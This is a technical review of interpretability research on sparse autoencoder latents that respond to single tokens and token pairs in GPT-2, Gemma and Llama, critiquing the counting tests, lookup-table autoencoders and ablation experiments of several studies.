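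A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if " Obama" is the only token, every head in the first block puts all its weight on it. A head that normally copies the previous token then copies " Obama" itself, and the result resembles the text " Obama Obama". With a start token, this head copies the start token instead. The input still has context, because " Obama" is now at the beginning of a text, so a latent for words that open a document would also fire.

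The start token also puts every tested token at position 1. In Bloom's dictionary for GPT-2's embeddings, the first few positions each have at least one latent of their own. The latent for position 1 would fire on all 50,257 inputs and could be miscounted as a token latent. A latent that fires on " Obama" only at later positions would not fire in this test. At the embedding site, the full pass through all tokens and positions avoids both problems.

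### What the bigram figure includes

The bigram figure of almost 70 percent is hard to interpret, because a latent that fires on " Obama" also fires on every pair that ends in " Obama". A count of latents that respond to pairs therefore includes single-token latents unless the researcher removes them, and Dooms and Wilhelm do not report doing so. If all their single-token latents are among the 70 percent, only 25 to 35 percent of the dictionary's latents need a pair. The hand labels suggest a similar or smaller share, since they include bigrams for only four of the 21 latents.

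This kind of count is easy to check at GPT-2's embedding site. The activations there contain no information about the previous token, so the true number of input-bigram latents is zero. But every token latent at that site would still fire on some common pair. Any bigram latents counted there are errors, and their share would show how far to trust the same count in later layers.

One correction is to run both [start, a, b] and [start, b] and keep only the latents that fire on b in the first input but not in the second. The table below illustrates this with five hypothetical latents at the first-block output, showing each latent's activation at the last token.

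| What the latent detects | [start, Barack, Obama] | [start, Obama] | [start, Barack, was] | [start, Michelle, Obama] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is "Obama" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Barack" followed by "Obama" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The previous token is "Barack" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Obama", except after "Barack" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Four of these latents fire on "Barack Obama", but only one is specific to the pair. Comparing the first two columns rules out the plain "Obama" latent and leaves three. One of the three depends only on the previous token, as the input with "was" shows. Another responds to position 2, where "Obama" stands once "Barack" is added before it. The input with "Michelle" identifies this latent, because "Obama" is at position 2 there too.

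The latent in the last row is easy to overlook because it does not fire on the pair. Feature absorption would produce this pattern if the pair latent fired in place of a general "Obama" latent. The comparison should therefore include latents that stop firing as well as those that start.

### Neurons that respond to pairs

Studies of single neurons provided the first direct evidence that early layers represent input bigrams. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested the Pythia models on 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They looked for neurons that fire on the full term but not when either word is paired with a different word, a test that excludes most of the false positives in the table above. They left out the first layer because Pythia's first MLP receives only the current token.

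They found many neurons in the next few layers that passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word sequences. For example, one neuron in the second block of Pythia-70M fired on "prime factors", but most of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would not have connected the neuron with "prime factors".

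Several such neurons together can still identify a pair. In one layer, the summed activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated this term almost perfectly from everything else the researchers had observed. They explain that word pairs are well suited to superposition because only one pair can end at a given position, so two pairs that share a neuron are never present at the same time. A sparse autoencoder should be able to separate these pairs, since each is rare and has its own combination of neurons.

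In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either on or off. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and the neuron fired on at least 95 percent of those tokens' occurrences. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, usually for variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and " titles".

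For bigrams, Voita and colleagues counted how many different token pairs it takes to cover 95 percent of a neuron's activations. This is a better measure than asking whether the neuron fires on some pair. Covering the activations of a detector for "the" takes many pairs, because many words come before "the", whereas a detector for one pair is covered by that pair alone. The measure fails only for tokens that nearly always follow the same token, such as "Angeles" after "Los". As with single tokens, larger models had more specialised neurons, and the gap between small and large models was even wider.

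The same study also found position ranges, like those in Bloom's dictionary, without using an autoencoder. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons fire only within certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all positions. A model with position embeddings can therefore divide positions into ranges by itself.

### Pairs in the first attention layer

Token pairs can already affect the output of GPT-2's first attention sublayer, because the current token influences how much a head copies from an earlier one. For example, a head can attend more to " Barack" when the current token is " Obama".

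Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. The first layer was by far the simplest:

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable latents, out of 30 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
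| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |

"Loss recovered" is 100 percent if replacing the heads' output with the dictionary's reconstruction doesn't change the model's loss, and 0 percent if the reconstruction is no better than setting the output to zero. Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each head. In layers 0 to 3, these were mainly single-token and bigram latents. Kissane and colleagues don't report separate counts for the two kinds. They judged the latents from examples of text, without testing each token of a pair separately, so some bigram latents may need only one of the two tokens to activate.

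Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived the pairs from the weights instead. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents on each head of GPT-2 small and used Bloom's dictionaries to describe what the head receives. In the first layer this is the dictionary for the embeddings, so most of the inputs are tokens. Let $d_k$ and $d_q$ be the decoder directions of an input latent at an earlier position and one at the current position, and let $u$ be the encoder direction of a latent in the head's output. Two numbers then describe how the pair affects the output latent:

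$$\text{attention score} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k \qquad\qquad \text{value score} = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The attention score indicates how strongly the current token makes the head attend to the earlier one. The value score indicates how much the earlier token activates the output latent when the head attends to it. If both are high, the pair should make the latent fire. For one latent in the first layer, the highest-scoring pair was "If" followed by " then", with an attention score of 0.132 and a value score of 0.139. The latent did fire on "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then".

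The two words are several tokens apart in that sentence, so this is a skip-gram, not an input bigram. A test with [start, If, then] wouldn't distinguish a skip-gram from a bigram, so one would also have to run [start, If, x, then], where x is a neutral word. The weights alone aren't enough to tell, because the score for a token pair doesn't include the distance between the tokens. GPT-2's position embeddings affect attention separately, and some of the high-scoring inputs for the same latent were positional latents.

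Some first-layer latents also depend on a token being absent. One fires on "com" at the end of a web address, after "://". If "twitter" appears in the address, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the latent. Friedman and colleagues found a possible suppressing token for more than a quarter of first-layer latents. When they added such tokens to the start of real examples, the activations fell, and adding more copies lowered them further.

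About 100 token pairs were enough to describe most latents fairly well across the model, and results were better in early layers. But this evaluation was lenient. It compared the texts that activated a latent most with random texts on which the latent was inactive, and few of those random texts would contain just one token of a pair. A rule for " then" alone might therefore have done well on many of the same examples.

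### The strongest test of input bigrams

The phrase test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, described in the previous section, comes closest to the full comparison in the table of imaginary latents because its negative examples include each word without the other. They took common two-word phrases from a billion tokens of web text and chose the 1,500 whose words occur together most often relative to how common each word is.

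Single transcoder latents detected the phrases best in the first layer. For Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.988 in the first layer and between 0.964 and 0.985 in the next five. Qwen 3 4B also scored highest in the first layer, at 0.992.

In a broader comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons and transcoder latents on 113 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or sentiment. Neurons did as well or better on average in every model, and transcoder latents consistently did better only on tasks about bigrams. This is probably because common pairs vastly outnumber neurons. A comparison of two models supports this explanation. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 90,000 neurons per layer in its 128 small expert networks, and for 20 percent of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best of these neurons contained the phrase. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, and this was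 true for none of the phrases.

For each phrase, the test picks the best of 262,144 latents, so it shows that pair latents exist but not how common they are. Even if each of the 1,500 phrases had a different latent, these would make up only 0.6 percent of the transcoder's latents. Dooms and Wilhelm asked what share of all latents respond to pairs, and a reliable answer would require controls like these for every latent in the dictionary.

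### Token frequency and dictionary size

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the many token latents to an imbalance in the training data. Each piece of text gives the autoencoder one activation per position, and a few short sequences occur over a million times as often as rare ones. The autoencoder therefore reduces its average error most by representing the common sequences accurately.

This explains latents in deeper layers only if activations there still depend mainly on the last few tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on 38,000 texts by comparing the activation at each text's last token with the activation of every vocabulary token in isolation. The closest match was the actual last token, or a near-identical spelling of it, more than 20 percent of the time in every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three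 tokens alone generally approximated the activation well.

The reconstruction errors fit the explanation too. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the dictionaries reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and common tokens activated fewer latents. The error also fell as frequency rose among the 92,000 most common bigrams, but less clearly. Pairs with a low error included "of the" and "in the", whose second token is very common, so the dictionary may simply be good at reconstructing "the".

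The correlation may come from the autoencoder's training data, or from GPT-2 itself, which saw common tokens more often during its own training and may represent them more clearly. Training a second autoencoder on the same activations, but with rare tokens repeated until they are as frequent as common ones, would distinguish these explanations. If token frequency in the autoencoder's training data is the cause, the second autoencoder should have many more latents for rare tokens than the first.

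Dictionary size also affects how specific latents are to particular tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm took a series of layer-8 dictionaries of increasing size, also trained by Bloom, and counted how many isolated tokens strongly activated each latent. The smallest dictionaries had hardly any latents for single tokens or small groups of tokens. Medium-sized ones had latents that each covered several tokens, generally with similar meanings, and the largest had more latents specific to particular tokens. This pattern, called feature splitting, agrees with the prediction that a dictionary with too few latents has to merge similar tokens.

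The trend may not hold for very large dictionaries. In the one-layer model of the previous section, larger dictionaries split single tokens further by context, so that "the" in algebra had a different latent from "the" in physics. Such latents might not respond to an isolated "the". A very large dictionary could then seem to have fewer token latents, even though it has more latents for "the" than a smaller one.

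### Giving the autoencoder the token

If an autoencoder learns token latents mainly to lower its reconstruction error, it should stop doing so once it gets the token for free. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this with a table that has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to its output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}[v]$$

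Here $v$ is the current token, which the researcher supplies. Each vector in the table starts as half the activation that its token produces after a start token, and training then adjusts it. The table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the autoencoder, because each vector changes only when its own token occurs.

The results for GPT-2 small were large:

- At layer 8, dictionaries with a table needed about 25 percent fewer active latents to reach the same reconstruction quality.
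- In layers 5 to 11, TopK dictionaries with a table matched the final quality of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times faster.
- Fewer than 5 percent of the latents in the layer-8 dictionaries with a table responded strongly to any isolated token.

The last result supports the idea that token latents mostly serve reconstruction. But *Tokenized SAEs* also reports that between 10 and 50 percent of the latents were dead in the dictionaries with a table, in some cases twice as many as in those without one. Dead latents respond to no token, so they lower the percentage. If half of a dictionary were dead, 5 percent of all latents would be 10 percent of the live ones, still a far smaller share than in Bloom's dictionaries.

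Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five layer-8 dictionaries without knowing which dictionary they came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). With a table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK dictionaries and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU dictionaries. They caution that the sample is small.

### Is the comparison fair?

A reader of the online version objected that the table adds about 50,000 vectors to the dictionary, and that an ordinary autoencoder might do just as well with the same number of extra latents. The table contains 38.6 million numbers, twice as many as the encoder and decoder combined of the 12,288-latent dictionary it accompanies.

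Dooms and Wilhelm replied that the table helps only with reconstruction and that they don't count its vectors as latents, since each one is either present or absent and can't vary in strength. They had also compared dictionaries of different sizes. One with a table and 6,144 latents did better than an ordinary one with 49,152:

| | With table | Without table |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,144 | 49,152 |
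| Table vectors | 50,257 | 0 |
| Directions available for reconstruction | 56,401 | 49,152 |
| Weights, in millions | 48 | 75 |

The ordinary dictionary had more weights in total, so extra parameters alone don't explain the difference. But both had trained on only 130 million tokens, and the ordinary one was still improving slightly faster near the end. Dooms and Wilhelm also admitted that a bug had kept the table at its starting values in most of the runs that compared sizes. The published study acknowledges the same mistake for its ReLU dictionaries with a table. The bug probably made the tables look worse than they are, but it leaves the comparison unfinished. The reader proposed a fairer one, with an equal number of directions, one fewer active latent for the dictionary with the table, and 300 million training tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed it was fair, but their study doesn't include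 it.

Besides the difference in size, the table is always given the correct token, while an ordinary autoencoder has to infer it from the activation. Faster training with a table therefore does not show that the autoencoder recovers token identity better, because the table takes over that task.

In an ordinary dictionary with 49,152 latents, about 25 percent had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.9 with some token vector in the table. That is roughly 12,000 latents for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so most tokens had no latent of their own, even though the dictionary was nearly large enough to give each one a latent.

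The table's vectors also identify tokens well. For texts of 128 tokens, the vector closest to the final activation belonged to the correct last token 98 percent of the time at layer 5 and 88 percent at layer 10, compared with only 35 to 77 percent for the untrained starting vectors. But different tokens can have nearly the same vector. The median similarity between a token's vector and its closest neighbour was 0.89, and the close pairs included "The" and " The". A later part of the model that reads one of these directions may therefore be using a whole group of tokens.

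At GPT-2's embedding site, a table could store the token embeddings exactly, and the latents would only have to represent position. A table would be more useful at the first-block output, where it could capture most of what depends on the current token alone, including the first MLP's response to it, and leave the latents to represent earlier tokens and combinations of tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm did not train a dictionary there, but it would be a good place to look for input-bigram latents, provided each candidate also passed the tests with the two words apart.

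## Counting single-token latents in published dictionaries and removing them

Dooms and Wilhelm looked for token latents in GPT-2's dictionaries. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger collection of 3.9 million latents from every layer of six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They then deleted some of the token latents to see how the models' output changed.

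They sort the dictionaries into three families. The first combines Bloom's ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, the second is Llama Scope, and the third is a set of BatchTopK dictionaries for two of the Gemma models.

### Three conditions for a single-token latent

Their main test, called the activation test here, uses each latent's 20 strongest activations on Neuronpedia. A latent counts as single-token if it meets three conditions:

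- The gap ratio is at least 0.3. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two strongest activations, the gap ratio is $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$.
- The lexical purity is at least 0.6, so at least 12 of the 20 slots belong to the same word. Capital letters and leading spaces make no difference.
- The top token is a complete word, meaning that it begins with a space. This excludes word fragments.

One GPT-2 latent that passes has " follow" as its top token. Its gap ratio is 0.40, so if its strongest activation were 10, the next would be 6. Its purity is 1.00, and " follow" is a complete word. But its other top tokens are "Follow", "follows", "followed" and "following", most of which the purity formula would treat as different words. Cho and colleagues explain that their code also groups words with the same stem, so a "single-token" latent can represent a family of related words. By the stricter standard of token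 identity, this latent has poor precision for each of its five forms.

### The counts

In GPT-2 small, 364 latents pass the activation test, and 331 of them (91 percent) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17 and no later layer has more than four. The published shares fall as models get larger:

| Model | Share over all layers | Share in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.48% | 1.35% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47% | 0.50% |
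| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14% | 0.01% |

Llama 3.1 8B has almost none, and Cho and colleagues report that the share in Gemma 2 9B is 46 times as high.

Cho and colleagues get their all-layer figure of 1.48 percent for GPT-2 by adding up the single-token latents from all 12 layers and dividing by the number of latents in one layer. Dividing by all 294,912 latents gives 0.12 percent. For Gemma 2 2B, the reported share over all layers is lower than the share in layer 0 alone, which would be impossible if both figures had the same denominator and came from the same test. The 0.50 percent corresponds to 82 latents, which the study elsewhere attributes to a different test, described below. The decline in layer 0 therefore seems to mix two methods.

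The counts for GPT-2 also depend heavily on the conditions:

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents | Label contains the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 81% |

The last column shows how often Neuronpedia's automatically written label contains the latent's top token. For latents that fail the test, the label contains it only 8 percent of the time, so the test does pick up a real difference between latents. But the drop from 4,227 to 364 comes entirely from the complete-word condition, which doesn't measure how well a latent tracks its token. A latent that fires only on "kowski" is still a token latent, but this condition excludes it because "kowski" isn't a complete word.

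Even the figure of 364 is hard to reproduce. When Cho and colleagues re-exported the data with shorter lists, they counted between 164 and 219 latents. They note that the old and new exports are not on a common scale.

### Would a perfect token latent pass?

Suppose a latent fires on every " Obama" with strength 5 and on nothing else. Whether it passes depends on what the 20 slots contain, which the study's description leaves unclear.

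If the 20 slots contain occurrences in text, all of them are " Obama" with strength 5. Purity is 1, but the gap ratio is (5 − 5)/5 = 0, so the latent fails. If the slots contain 20 different vocabulary entries, the gap ratio is (5 − 0)/5 = 1, but " Obama" fills only one slot, so purity is 0.05 and the latent also fails. The latent can pass only if the list omits every token on which it does not fire and purity is calculated from the shorter list.

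The purity formula counts how often a token appears in the list, which suggests that the list contains token occurrences. But the published examples include several forms of the same word, which suggests that it contains different vocabulary entries. The examples also suggest that the list's length varied. With 20 slots, purity must be a multiple of 0.05, but seven of the eight published examples have values that are not, such as 0.64 and 0.91.

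If the slots are occurrences, the problem is worst at GPT-2's embedding site. Chughtai and Lau found that token latents there hardly respond to position, so two occurrences of the same token should produce almost the same activation, and a faithful token latent would have a gap ratio close to zero. Cho and colleagues call all latents that fail their test "polysemantic", which normally means having several unrelated meanings. In their plots, the activations of these latents decline slowly from the strongest to the tenth, while those of single-token latents drop to about 30 percent. A latent that responds equally to every " Obama" would have the flatter profile.

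Earlier results on the same dictionaries suggest that the test misses many single-token latents. Only about 50 of the roughly 19,700 live latents in Bloom's layer-0 dictionary encode position, so nearly all the rest must respond to one or more tokens. Many probably respond to several, but it seems unlikely that only 331 respond to just one.

The contrast is sharper at layer 8, where the activation test finds one single-token latent among 24,576. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled a sample of 21 layer-8 latents by hand, and nine responded to a single token. Their definition was looser, but that can hardly explain the difference. The 364 latents are better understood as a small selection with an unusual activation profile than as a count of GPT-2's token latents.

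### Which tokens have a latent

Cho and colleagues also ranked the tokens of the layer-0 latents by frequency. Two thirds of the single-token latents stand for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They call this range a "Goldilocks zone" and suggest that the most common words need no latent of their own because the model can rely on context for them.

This explanation doesn't suit the embedding site, where there is no context, and the figures don't require it. The three frequency bands contain very different numbers of tokens:

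| Frequency rank | Share of single-token latents | Approximate latents | Tokens in the band | Latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 5.7% | 19 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 66.5% | 220 | 9,000 | 24 |
| above 10,000 | 27.8% | 92 | 40,257 | 2 |

Relative to its size, the top band has nearly as many latents as the middle one. The large drop is among rare tokens, as expected for a dictionary with half as many latents as there are tokens. This is some evidence about what the autoencoder does when it has too few latents, although it covers only the latents that passed the test.

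### Comparing layer 0 across models

The decline from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B could be due to model size, but the dictionaries differ in two other ways that matter.

"Layer 0" means the embeddings in the GPT-2 dictionaries but the first block's output in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The GPT-2 dictionary for the first block's output is labelled layer 1, and it has 17 single-token latents (0.07 percent), compared with 331 in the layer 0 dictionary. GPT-2's published share at this site is therefore smaller than Gemma 2 2B's, although the two figures appear to come from different tests.

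The number of vocabulary tokens per latent also differs between models. It is about two for GPT-2, about four for Llama 3.1 8B (roughly 128,000 tokens and 32,768 latents), and about 16 for Gemma 2 (roughly 256,000 tokens and 16,384 latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries studied). With 16 tokens per latent, each latent could still represent a single common token, but there is more benefit in merging tokens with similar embeddings.

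Cho and colleagues' appendix allows an estimate of this effect, because it applies the test to GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths. The share was 0.8 percent with 3,072 latents (16 tokens per latent) and 1.48 percent with 24,576 latents (two tokens per latent). The model and vocabulary were the same, so having fewer latents for the same tokens roughly halved the share. That would account for more than half of the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, without considering model size.

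Neither problem affects the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have the same vocabulary, dictionary width and sites. Cho and colleagues rightly call it their cleanest comparison of scale. But the decline from 0.47 to 0.14 percent does not hold under a different test.

### A test that uses only the weights

Because the activation test finds almost nothing in Llama Scope, Cho and colleagues needed another way to choose latents for deletion. This decoder test works as follows:

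1. Calculate the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and every row of the model's embedding matrix.
2. Take the token with the highest cosine as the latent's target.
3. Calculate the gap ratio from the two highest cosines instead of the two strongest activations.
4. Keep the latent if its gap ratio is in the top 1 percent for its layer, its highest cosine is above 0.2 and its target is not whitespace or a special token.

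For example, if a decoder direction had a cosine of 0.65 with " Obama" and 0.30 with the next closest token, the gap ratio would be 0.54. The ratio doesn't depend on how strongly the latent fires or how much its activation varies, so a latent with steady activations has no disadvantage.

In Llama Scope, the decoder test finds 2,872 latents across 32 layers. Each fired on its target token at least once in 4,096 passages, though this is a minimal check because a latent could also fire on a hundred other tokens. Still, Llama Scope clearly seemed to have almost no token latents largely because of the activation test.

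The highest gap ratio that Cho and colleagues mention for Llama Scope is 0.17, compared with 0.76 for Gemma Scope. They attribute Llama Scope's smaller gaps to the fixed threshold that He and colleagues substituted for TopK after training. But a threshold sets weak activations to zero and leaves strong ones unchanged, so it is not obvious why it would reduce the gap between a latent's two strongest activations. The gaps may be small because the Llama Scope latents fire with much the same strength at every occurrence of their token, as good token latents should.

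The decoder test gives these results for layer 0, which is the first-block output in every row:

| Model | Dictionary | Tokens per latent | Latents found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 16 | 82 | 0.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 16 | 76 | 0.46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 16 | 89 | 0.54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 8 | 260 | 0.79% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 8 | 236 | 0.72% |
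| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 4 | 280 | 0.85% |

Llama Scope now has the highest share, nearly twice that of Gemma 2 9B. Over all layers, Gemma 2 9B has 0.55 percent and Llama 0.27 percent, so they differ by a factor of two instead of 46. The two sizes of Gemma 2 have almost the same share. Shares are higher where there are fewer tokens per latent, which is consistent with crowding having an effect, but the training methods differ too.

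The original factor of 46 probably rests on very few latents. Cho and colleagues don't report the counts behind it, but 23 latents in Gemma 2 9B and one in Llama would give both the 0.14 percent and a ratio of exactly 46. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covered five models and 3.5 million latents, describes the same 46-fold gap as a difference in layer 0. This doesn't fit the later figures, which imply only one or two single-token latents in layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B.

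The decoder test is no better for counting single-token latents. It keeps only the top 1 percent of gap ratios, so it could never find more than about 328 latents in a Llama Scope layer, even if all 32,768 were perfect token latents. In layer 1 it finds exactly 328. This ceiling also undermines Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the share of single-token latents hardly depends on the dictionary's activation function. Most of the dictionaries they compared at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had shares between 0.92 and 0.99 percent, but the test would give just under 1 percent for any dictionary with enough latents close to some token embedding.

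The test also favours tokens when no other token has a similar embedding. If " Obama" and "Obama" have similar embeddings, a latent for either will have a high cosine with both, and its gap ratio will be low. The tokens that the test found in both Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK dictionaries include programming and typesetting terms such as "createElement", "operatorname" and "mathbf".

### Decoder directions

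The latents' decoder directions provide evidence that doesn't depend on their activations. At GPT-2's embedding site, the decoder directions of latents that pass the activation test have an average cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 for the others. The claim that single-token latents are 4.7 times more tightly clustered is based on this ratio. However, a cosine of 0.103 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the directions are not close in absolute terms.

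Part of the clustering may come from how the latents were selected. Every accepted latent has a top token with a leading space, and such tokens may well share a component in their embeddings. Without the complete-word condition, the ratio falls from 4.7 to 3.4, but some clustering remains, so the condition can't be the only cause.

The cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the embedding of its top token measures recovery more directly. It averages 0.67 for the single-token latents and 0.39 for the other, "polysemantic" latents. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.04, and a latent that simply added its token's embedding row would score 1, so the single-token latents match the embedding directions only partially. The 0.39 average is also well above chance, which again suggests that many of the "polysemantic" latents are tied to particular tokens.

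Cho and colleagues add that the unembedding matrix gives the highest score to the latent's own top token in 89 percent of cases, against 12 percent for the others. This is hardly separate evidence in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

They also compared whole dictionaries from neighbouring layers by measuring the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the 50 most important directions of each decoder matrix. The overlap was 0.26 between GPT-2's layers 0 and 1, and above 0.9 between later layers. Two random sets of 50 directions in 768 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.22, so the main directions at the embedding site and the first-block output are almost unrelated. About 87 percent of the layer-0 latents had no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3.

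This shows how much the first block of GPT-2 changes the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B has a similarly low value of 0.23 between layers 0 and 1, which Cho and colleagues treat as confirmation. But those dictionaries come after the first and second blocks, so the value measures the change across the second block. Random sets of directions in Gemma's larger space would score about 0.13, so more of the structure survives there.

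The change of direction can also make the decoder test miss single-token latents. If a model's first block rewrites " Obama" so that the information no longer points along the original embedding row, even a perfect " Obama" latent at the block's output will have a low cosine with that row.

### Deleting latents

Counting latents shows only that a dictionary contains directions that resemble tokens or latents that fire on them. A dictionary could introduce a direction that improves reconstruction but has no effect on the model's later computation. Testing whether that computation depends on a latent's direction requires an intervention, such as deleting the latent.

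Cho and colleagues chose latents with the decoder test and ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens. Wherever latent $i$ was active with strength $f_i$, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. They then let the model finish its computation and measured how the score (logit) of the latent's target token changed. As controls, they deleted other latents from the same dictionary with similar activation strengths, at the same positions, and measured the same token's score.

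In 178 of 208 layers, deleting single-token latents lowered the target's score significantly more than deleting the controls did, after correction for multiple tests. The total excludes GPT-2 because Cho and colleagues tested only one of its layers.

| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant effect | Layers that disturb a later layer | Recovery | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
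| GPT-2 small | Bloom | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 27% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% | −0.0024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% | −0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% | −0.0055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% | −0.0030 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% | −0.0270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% | −0.3744 |
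| DeepSeek | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% | −0.0031 |

Most effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the target token by about a quarter of a percent, but in Llama the median deletion lowers them by 31 percent. Across the models, deletions hurt predictions of numbers and function words most, while only 13 percent of latents for content nouns changed the score by more than 0.1.

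Deletions at the first block's output had a significant effect in both sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama, but not in Gemma 3 1B with either dictionary. The average change was −0.18 in Gemma 2 9B and only −0.006 in Llama. One block later, the average change in Llama was −1.83, the largest of any layer.

### What the score measures

A model's scores at a given position are predictions of the next token. In "We met Barack Obama", Cho and colleagues would delete the " Obama" latent at " Obama" and then check the model's score for a second " Obama" as the next token. But the current token's identity is mainly useful for predicting what usually follows it, such as a verb. The experiment doesn't measure those predictions, so a small effect on the score for " Obama" doesn't show that the latent is unimportant.

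The choice of latents could also produce an effect by itself. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same table for embedding and unembedding. A decoder direction close to the row for " Obama" therefore also raises the score of " Obama" as the next token, so subtracting that direction should lower the score whether or not the latent detects anything.

Cho and colleagues tested this with controls whose decoder directions were about as close to the target's embedding as those of the single-token latents. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 315 such controls in five layers. Deleting them had a median effect of +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token latents, which is good evidence that the direction alone isn't responsible. But close matches were scarce, and most latents in Llama had none. When they used the nearest available controls instead, the single-token latents still had a significantly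 larger effect in eight of nine cases. At layer 1 of Llama, however, deleting the controls lowered the score by 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, even though the controls were much less aligned with the token.

### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, deletions in later layers had a larger effect on the final score. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the effect averaged −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Late deletions change the output almost directly because few layers remain to alter or compensate for them.

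Cho and colleagues measured how much deletions disturbed later layers. They applied the unembedding matrix to the stream after each later layer, a method known as the logit lens, and checked how the reading for the target token changed. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in the first quarter of the layers disturbed later layers 7 to 16 times as much as deletions in the last quarter, depending on the dictionary. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an early deletion has more later layers to disturb.

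Llama doesn't follow the pattern for the final score. Its averages peak in layer 1, then stay between −0.45 and −0.99 up to layer 20 with no steady rise, and are mostly smaller in the remaining layers. Damage to the output therefore grows with depth in Gemma but not in all the models.

### Is Llama Scope more redundant?

"Recovery" in the table also uses the logit lens. Cho and colleagues ranked all vocabulary tokens by their scores before and after the deletion, at the layer where it was made. A latent counts as recovered if its target's average rank stays within twice its earlier value, with a floor of 5, so a target that drops from rank 100 to rank 190 still counts. The recovery rate is 96 to 98 percent for Llama Scope and 62 to 71 percent for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope latents are "locally redundant", with other latents compensating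 for the missing one.

A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.1 8B has separate embedding and unembedding tables. The decoder test selects latents that point along a token's embedding row, but the logit lens uses the unembedding row, which can point in a different direction. Removing the latent may therefore barely change the target's rank at that layer, even if no other latent encodes the token. The large drop in Llama's final scores also makes redundancy doubtful, because removing a latent should have less effect if another can replace it.

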